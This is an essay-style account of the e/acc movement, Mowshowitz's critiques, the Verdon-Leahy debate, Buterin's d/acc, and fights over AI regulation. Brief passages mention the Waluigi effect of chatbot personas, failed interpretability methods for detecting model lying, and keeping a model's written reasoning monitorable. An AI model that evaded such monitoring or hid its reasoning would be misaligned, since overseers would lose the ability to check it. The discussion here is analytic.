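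Some readers objected to the choice of examples. One thought that a tree turns sunlight into heat better than bare soil does. The author replied that it depends on the colour of the soil, and that a very dark solar panel wired to a heater would probably do better than either. Another reader pointed out that England's result could still favour complex structures in some systems, even if it doesn't in the ones the post describes. That seems right, and it may help explain some of the first steps towards life, but it falls far short of establishing a law that favours stock markets.

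### From "favoured" to "good"

Even if the physics were sound, the notes would still need a reason why people should want what the universe favours. The LessWrong post compares this to falling out of an aeroplane, when you can't choose whether to obey gravity. If thermodynamics guaranteed growth, e/acc would be unnecessary, but if people can slow growth down, they need a reason other than physics to decide whether to do so.

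A reader of the founding notes tried to supply one. He said the idea was always to recognise that life is worth expanding, not to accept whatever happens. By that reasoning, a virus that wiped out humanity would be bad because it would reduce life's chances of spreading. This view is reasonable, but it is a moral premise that doesn't depend on Jeremy England's work, and someone who rejected it would not be making a mistake about physics.

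Jezos and bayeslord also argue for growth on more practical grounds. They want to preserve life and intelligence, and they think a civilisation that wants to last should expand beyond the solar system, where most free energy lies. Mowshowitz could accept much of this. But in this argument growth is valuable because it helps something survive, so it matters a great deal what survives.

Two future civilisations might each use a tenth of the Sun's output. In the first, people use the energy for homes, travel, music, medicine and things not yet invented. In the second, machines that feel nothing have replaced everyone, and they use it to build more machines. Both civilisations capture the same free energy and give off the same heat, so they score the same on a measure based on energy use, and anyone who prefers the first is judging them by something else.

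The notes answer that there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences, meaning capable minds with no inner experience, because conscious minds will outcompete them. Much depends on this claim, but the notes offer almost no support for it. England's formulas have no term for consciousness. One reader commenting on the notes asked why a mind would need feelings to optimise anything, and suggested that it might save energy without them. A LessWrong reader took Verdon's side, arguing that evolution gave people consciousness because it was the shortest route to their abilities, though he did not think happiness was much of an advantage. Neither side had any evidence, and another reader reasonably asked both for some.

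The claim about zombies also doesn't imply that humans would survive, since conscious machines could outcompete unconscious ones in a world with no humans left. Jezos and bayeslord don't treat this as a problem. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

### Whether Verdon accepts extinction

Mowshowitz spent little time on the physics in December 2023. He accused Verdon of knowingly favouring humanity's probable end, then agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder known for warning about AI, that this left little to debate. In their view, Verdon expects roughly the same future as they do but calls it good, while they call it terrible. Mowshowitz said that such a universe "would not provide anything that I value", and that he wanted a future in which people survive.

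This is the right reply to someone who says that growth is good because the universe favours it, since that argument lacks a moral premise. It is less clear that Verdon holds this view. Several readers thought Mowshowitz had misread him. One complained that the post spent a lot of time on what Yudkowsky thinks Verdon thinks. That reader quoted the founding notes at length and said that the charge of not caring about consciousness seemed "literally entirely false". Another passed on a friend's view that Verdon trusts markets to keep AI friendly, so he doesn't expect it to kill anyone. On this reading, Verdon would be glad for AI to carry on if an asteroid killed all the humans, but he doesn't want AI to kill them.

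The readers have a good case, since the notes welcome conscious machines as successors without predicting that people will die. Later in the same post, Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that Verdon puts growth ahead of nearly everything else, "including the risk of human extinction". This is weaker because a person can accept the risk of extinction without thinking it will probably happen. Mowshowitz was confident that Verdon would endorse the stronger statement too, and may have had tweets in mind.

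The disagreement is also partly factual. Yudkowsky described a factual disagreement as one with someone who predicts that AIs built to almost any design would care about other sentient minds for their own sake, and who would back off if convinced otherwise. One reader replied that he believed this, with some caveats. Verdon's claim about zombies is a similar but weaker prediction, because a conscious machine need not care about anyone else. If he is wrong, he has reason to slow down by his own standards.

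Even so, evidence could not settle the whole disagreement. If Verdon turned out to be right that conscious machines will inherit the universe, Mowshowitz would still object to the loss of humanity.

### The debate with Leahy

A debate might have settled what Verdon believed, and one reader thought it would be valuable even if the two sides only found that they agreed about outcomes. Mowshowitz wanted to see one, but Verdon declined when Dwarkesh Patel offered to stream a debate live, without a moderator who might be unfair. By Mowshowitz's account, Verdon also accused Patel of being a crypto grifter, and had earlier backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks.

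Verdon kept his promise to debate Connor Leahy, and the recording came out in early 2024 as *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*. They talked for well over two hours about entropy, competition, heavy-handed laws and how to prevent power from becoming too concentrated. Mowshowitz wrote eighty notes on the debate. He thought two versions of "Based Beff Jezos" appeared in it, and that a third, the one on Twitter, did not.

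Mowshowitz called the first version of Jezos "Actually Based". This Jezos accepts that there are trade-offs and argues about how large they are. Mowshowitz thought he was wrong about some central matters but would happily work with him. He found that he, Leahy and this Jezos had remarkably similar views of how the world works, and that on several questions he was much closer to Jezos than to mainstream opinion. He also conceded that Jezos had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which have no good answers yet.

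The second, "Bold Based", is civil but gets carried away with physics metaphors and makes claims that Mowshowitz considers false. Verdon kept moving between the two, which Mowshowitz compared to a motte and bailey, where someone defends a modest claim when challenged and asserts a much stronger one the rest of the time. Verdon would say something close to "all we are saying is" and then make a mild proposal, although he had asked for far more a few minutes earlier or would do so a few minutes later. He also kept changing his mind about whether to worship the growth of civilisation.

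The founding notes also make it easy to switch between the modest claim that dissipation helps decide which structures form and the bold claim that the universe wants a bigger economy. England's work supports the modest claim.

According to a LessWrong reader's summary of one exchange, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy, and Leahy challenged this goal by asking whether Verdon should then want to collapse the false vacuum. Such a collapse is a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy, releasing the difference and destroying everything in its path. The reader thought Leahy's question was in bad faith, but another thought it was fair because Verdon had introduced physics into the argument.

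That question is fair to ask of anyone whose stated goal is a physical quantity. Mowshowitz noted that Verdon briefly admitted, at least once, that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. That answer is sensible, but it gives up the argument from thermodynamics, because Verdon then has to weigh growth against his other values like everybody else.

Both men said afterwards that the discussion had gone well, but Verdon soon complained that Leahy had been grandstanding. Mowshowitz disagreed, because most of the first two hours were spent examining Verdon's views. He did admit that some of Leahy's questions were close to traps.

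Then the third Jezos, "Caustic Based", reappeared on Twitter and accused Leahy of calling for violence. Leahy had been arguing that society must limit competition, and had mentioned that laws are backed by force. Mowshowitz went back to the transcript and found only the ordinary idea that citizens give up violence and leave it to the state. He thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by bringing it up, and that Verdon had handled it well at the time, noting the slip without seeming alarmed. Mowshowitz said he was glad to have covered the debate in such detail once, but saw no need to do it again.

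## The "decel" label and the fight over regulation

In late 2023 accelerationists on Twitter kept asking people whether they were e/acc or a decel. Mowshowitz considered the question very strong evidence that the asker was a full accelerationist, since anyone else would have asked a better one. He argued against the question in his post on Verdon and in *AI #40*, his weekly issue from a few days earlier.

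### Who counts as a decel

Fortune reports that the word "decel" is often aimed at people who want to slow AI for safety. Mowshowitz replied that most of these people are above the 95th percentile in their support for technology. Calling them "decels" treats one exception to that support as a general dislike of progress, much as Andreessen did in his manifesto's list of enemies.

Even a friendly account like Not Boring's *Narrative Tug of War* can make this mistake. It describes the conflict between effective altruism and e/acc as the latest round in an old struggle between people who believe in growth and people who don't. Mowshowitz doesn't fit on either side. He wants growth, and he says he has never been an effective altruist and has "lots of issues" with the movement.

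He also thought the framing was bad tactics. He thought the question worked only on Twitter and in parts of Silicon Valley, even though it seems impossible to lose because nobody would choose to be a "decel". Elsewhere, he warned, accelerationists were "in for a rude awakening", because they would face politicians and the general public instead of pro-technology libertarians who have one particular worry and are mostly their natural allies.

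His third complaint was that the label makes conversation impossible. He wrote that accelerationists, including the movement's founder, often equated concern about AI with terrorism, and that others equated any AI regulation with future totalitarianism. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, records similar language about a residency for people who make videos on AI risk. Andreessen called the leaders of "AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon accused doomers of running "psyop factories". But Mowshowitz also described a private conversation with someone whose real position was far more reasonable than the one they had been signalling, and the two found a way forward.

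### Several positions under one name

Mowshowitz argued that e/acc had become loud by combining mutually exclusive positions, united by dislike of the supposed other side. He thought some of these positions were much more reasonable than others, and believed most people who used the label held one of the better ones.

His figure of roughly 15% for those who accept human extinction seems to come from Twitter. In *AI #40* he discussed a poll in which Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, asked self-described accelerationists what they believed. About 11% of the votes, some 200, were for the pro-extinction answer, and more than 1,000 were against extinction. Mowshowitz thought a second answer made sense only if the voter didn't really believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. He called a third answer sane but said people who held it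 were using a label that sent the wrong message.

A week later he wrote that surveys put the extinction group at "perhaps roughly 15%", but he didn't show how he reached that figure. Comparing only the 200 votes with the thousand or so on the other side gives about that number. But anyone on Twitter could vote in the poll, including opponents of e/acc and people who thought the extreme answer was funny. The poll is decent evidence that most accelerationists don't want humanity to end, but it doesn't reliably measure what share do.

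People who know the movement have since described its camps in more detail. One of them divided it roughly like this:

- **Successionists** follow Nick Land and think machines deserve to replace humans.
- **Provocateurs** fear that a campaign to pause AI would repeat the mistakes of the campaign against nuclear power. They say "accelerate at all costs" because it makes a better meme than what they actually believe.
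- **Decentralisers** might accept rules for some dangerous future system, but see current proposals as a way to concentrate power.
- **Critics of American policy towards China** agree that regulation is a power grab, and think its purpose is to hold China back.

Others added a large group of ordinary optimists, who expect AI to bring better medicine and more growth and see slowing it down as like delaying penicillin.

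These people want different laws. A decentraliser could support a narrow rule that an optimist would find pointless, and a successionist might object to any rule that kept humans in charge. Mowshowitz urged the reasonable ones to drop the label and state their positions and reasons.

Every political label covers people who disagree with each other. "Doomer" covers both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want companies to test it more carefully. Such grouping does more harm when the loudest members use an absolute slogan and the number of moderates makes that slogan look popular, as Mowshowitz thought had happened.

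### The Waluigi comparison

Mowshowitz called e/acc the Waluigi to effective altruism's Luigi. In Nintendo's Mario games, Waluigi is the spiteful opposite of Luigi, the hero's brother. AI researchers borrowed the name for the idea that training a chatbot to play one character makes its opposite easier to bring out. Mowshowitz said being effective altruism's opposite explained many of e/acc's positions and much of its hostility.

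The movement's origin supports him, since its founders made up the name to troll effective altruists. But e/acc kept much of what it was supposed to invert. Many people in and around effective altruism think that a mind could run on a computer and that the human body has no special moral importance, and both ideas appear in the founding notes. One reader passed on a description of the quarrel as "transhumanist infighting", mainly over whether markets will keep AI friendly without special effort.

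A later commentator thought many accelerationists were instead tired of moralising left-wing politics and took the opposite position to progressives on AI. Mowshowitz's evidence doesn't rule this out, because he mostly relies on how well the Waluigi comparison seems to fit. He also says that America's two main parties are Waluigis to each other, "to a non-trivial degree". If so, the comparison describes how rivals behave in general and explains rather little about e/acc.

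### A joke, a corrective and Mowshowitz's own manners

Mike Solana, who runs Pirate Wires, replied that e/acc wasn't a movement, only "a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He wrote that memes don't write several manifestos, put badges of loyalty in people's profiles or declare everyone who disagrees an enemy. A reader pointed out that groups who share a meme do all of these things. That is true, but it does little to support Solana's claim, because investors and founders were using the meme to argue about real laws.

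Other defenders take the movement more seriously. The New Atlantis calls accelerationism "an overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, and Not Boring describes a tug of war in which each team pulls hard to bring the knot back to somewhere acceptable. On this view, accelerationists can overstate their case because the other side is overstating its own. Mowshowitz had already described this reasoning in his dial of progress, where people choose arguments based on the direction they want to push. Listeners then can't tell which claims the speaker believes, so the provocateurs can hardly complain if people take "at all costs" literally.

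Mowshowitz doesn't always meet the standard he sets. He called e/acc "the pro-technology incarnation of Lawful Stupid", a role-playing game joke about characters who follow a code without any sense, and said the same of Andreessen's manifesto. "Waluigi" also defines people by what they oppose, which is the fault he finds in "decel". One reader thought the debate's angry tone was why he had misjudged Verdon's views after spending so long on them.

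Mowshowitz admitted that some people worried about AI had behaved badly too, but denied that the two sides were equally bad. He added that the accelerationists' behaviour was not evidence about AI, since he would have expected them to lose their tempers even if there were nothing to fear. In the same issue he linked to an unkind reply from the accelerationist Brian Chau and let Chau have the last word. He also defended the right of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to reject the views of equally qualified experts. Mowshowitz's insults are milder than calling someone a terrorist, but they still make it harder for a reasonable accelerationist to accept his advice.

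### Buterin's alternative

Mowshowitz found the conversation he wanted in Buterin's *My techno-optimism*. Buterin changes e/acc to d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His central idea is that people should first speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, including pandemic prevention, resilient supply chains, privacy tools, and systems that help people work out what is true.

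Mowshowitz endorsed nearly all of this for technologies other than AI. He also thought it was good advice for an AI company, which could build helpful products without bringing AGI closer. He was much less sure that it solved the problem of AGI itself, where he saw difficulties with each course Buterin considered:

- **One group builds AGI first.** That group could take over the world or become a minimal world government, even if its system worked as intended. Buterin and Mowshowitz both expect people to distrust anyone with that much power.
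- **Many groups build it at about the same time.** They would compete, and each would have reasons to hand more decisions to its machines. Mowshowitz had never seen anyone explain how this could settle into something people would accept.
- **Everyone waits ten years.** This option reliably won Buterin's Twitter polls, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the same choice would return when the ten years were up.
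- **People merge with AI.** Buterin hoped that links between brains and computers would keep humans involved. Mowshowitz thought the idea was confused and did nothing about the pressure to leave the slower, human part out.

Mowshowitz concluded that Buterin had stated the problem excellently but not solved it. People on both sides still praised the essay. Cowen recommended it and Andreessen called it "self-recommending", although it openly discusses existential risk. Mowshowitz attributed the accelerationists' approval to Buterin's reputation and the letters "acc". If he was right, some of them had been objecting more to the people and labels associated with an argument than to its content.

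In April 2026, a16z posted the debate between Buterin and Verdon on its main site as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* The two discussed whether anyone can steer AI progress and who would hold power over it. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents d/acc as accelerating "more carefully" to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Contrasting e/acc with d/acc is more useful than contrasting it with decel, because people can argue for caution without seeming to reject technology.

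### Two forecasts

The writer Alexey Guzey had predicted that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. In a December 2023 post, Mowshowitz was more cautious, and expected that within a year "we will have moved on to a different label".

He was about half right. In a later discussion, one person called e/acc a brief meme that had died and said London's large meetups had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another explained that the movement gave its members nothing to do except post. But the a16z podcast still billed the 2026 debate as "E/acc vs D/acc", and no single label has replaced "e/acc". Many people with similar views call themselves pro-AI.

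He also wrote that the whole thing was "almost designed to generate a backlash". In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. This fits his warning about what accelerationists would find outside Silicon Valley.

It doesn't show that e/acc caused the unease. The question was about AI, and most respondents have probably never heard of Beff Jezos. They have many other reasons for concern, including their jobs. One commentator from a rural state said that neighbours who opposed data centres talked about farmland, water and electricity prices, not extinction. Mowshowitz himself had written that even the more reasonable e/acc positions were "deeply unpopular" and would have met resistance however their supporters presented them. Attributing the backlash to e/acc's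 framing would require evidence that encountering the framing changed people's opinions.

### Who gains from regulation

Many accelerationists fear the people who would control AI more than they fear AI. In one sympathetic summary, a rogue AI is unlikely but a political faction capturing the industry is likely, so it would be worth doubling the first risk to halve the second. If the risks were 1% and 40%, this trade would add one percentage point to the risk of rogue AI and take twenty off the risk of political capture. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse extinction is than bad government, which people can sometimes reverse, and on whether 1% is anywhere near right.

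Mowshowitz agrees that big companies can bend regulation to their advantage. His example in *AI #40* was the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. France wanted to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. Cedric O, a former French technology minister who had once argued for aggressive regulation, was now working for the French AI company Mistral and helping to win the exemption. Mowshowitz wrote that under the proposal, start-ups would have to prove their products were safe, but the makers of the underlying models wouldn't have to give them the information they needed to do so.

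In this case the exemption protected the big technology companies, which complicates the accelerationists' claim that regulation protects them. Mowshowitz said he didn't much care whether those companies made more money, only whether people ended up alive and better off. He also recalled that people who worried about AI early on, himself included, had deliberately avoided alerting governments. They expected officials either to laugh or to say "get me some of this AI", and thought the second had eventually happened.

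### The "black box" statement

The argument over regulation depends partly on whether anyone understands how AI models reach their answers. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who downloads an open model can read these numbers, but reading them doesn't show why the model gives one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers try to work that out.

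In 2023 a16z told the US president in a submission, and later the UK Parliament in evidence, that AI models were no longer a "black box". It acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often use that term, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensures the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the passage, which appeared in both documents.

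The claim supported a wider argument for open source. In its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, a16z also told a House of Lords committee that open models let academics work without the restrictions of commercial licences. That benefit is real, and researchers need access to a model to study its internals, but having access doesn't mean they already understand what they find there.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter to the president, later said he hadn't proofread it. He and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, conceded the statement was untrue.

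Mowshowitz discussed the statement in his newsletter section "The Quest for Sane Regulations". Scott Alexander referred readers to it, and suggested that a16z either didn't understand the basics of a field it invests in or was committing perjury. Carmack's explanation suggests a third possibility, carelessness, but that isn't a very good excuse for a firm that gave the same assurance to a second government.

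Later research has made the claim look worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, describes what the field had yet to solve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that methods that worked on simple research models failed on real ones. Different teams mapped the concepts inside the same AI and got different results. A signal that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any text about awe, or to text with no obvious connection. Attempts to use the maps to detect lying generally did no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hoping that one technique would explain everything.

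Nanda still described models as "mysterious black boxes" when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He was more hopeful about reading the reasoning that some models write out in English before they answer. In the summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda calls this convenient but "very fragile", and says developers must avoid making the reasoning impossible to monitor.

### SB 1047 and the states

In 2024, California came close to regulating the largest AI models. Its bill SB 1047 would have required their developers to write safety plans, remain able to shut down models under their control, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. a16z campaigned against the bill, arguing that its thresholds were arbitrary and might later change to cover start-ups, and that developers of open models couldn't be responsible for what other people did with them.

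Mowshowitz supported the bill and went through its text in his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). He answered the concern about start-ups by saying that the final version exempted nearly all of them. It covered companies that spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model, or at least $10 million to modify a model that had cost that much to train, as well as operators of very large computing clusters. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to lower the $100 million threshold.

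That answers most of the worry about small companies training their own models. The objection about open source is harder to answer, because the original developer would have kept some responsibility for cheap modifications by other people. The developer would have had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety, but a company can't take back a model it has released to everyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might also be dangerous.

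The dispute then moved to Washington, where a16z wanted federal law to override state rules on AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote came closer than any opinion poll to the rude awakening Mowshowitz had predicted, though many senators were defending their states' powers, or laws protecting children and musicians, rather than thinking about extinction. The next month a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that announced it had more than $100 million to spend on elections.
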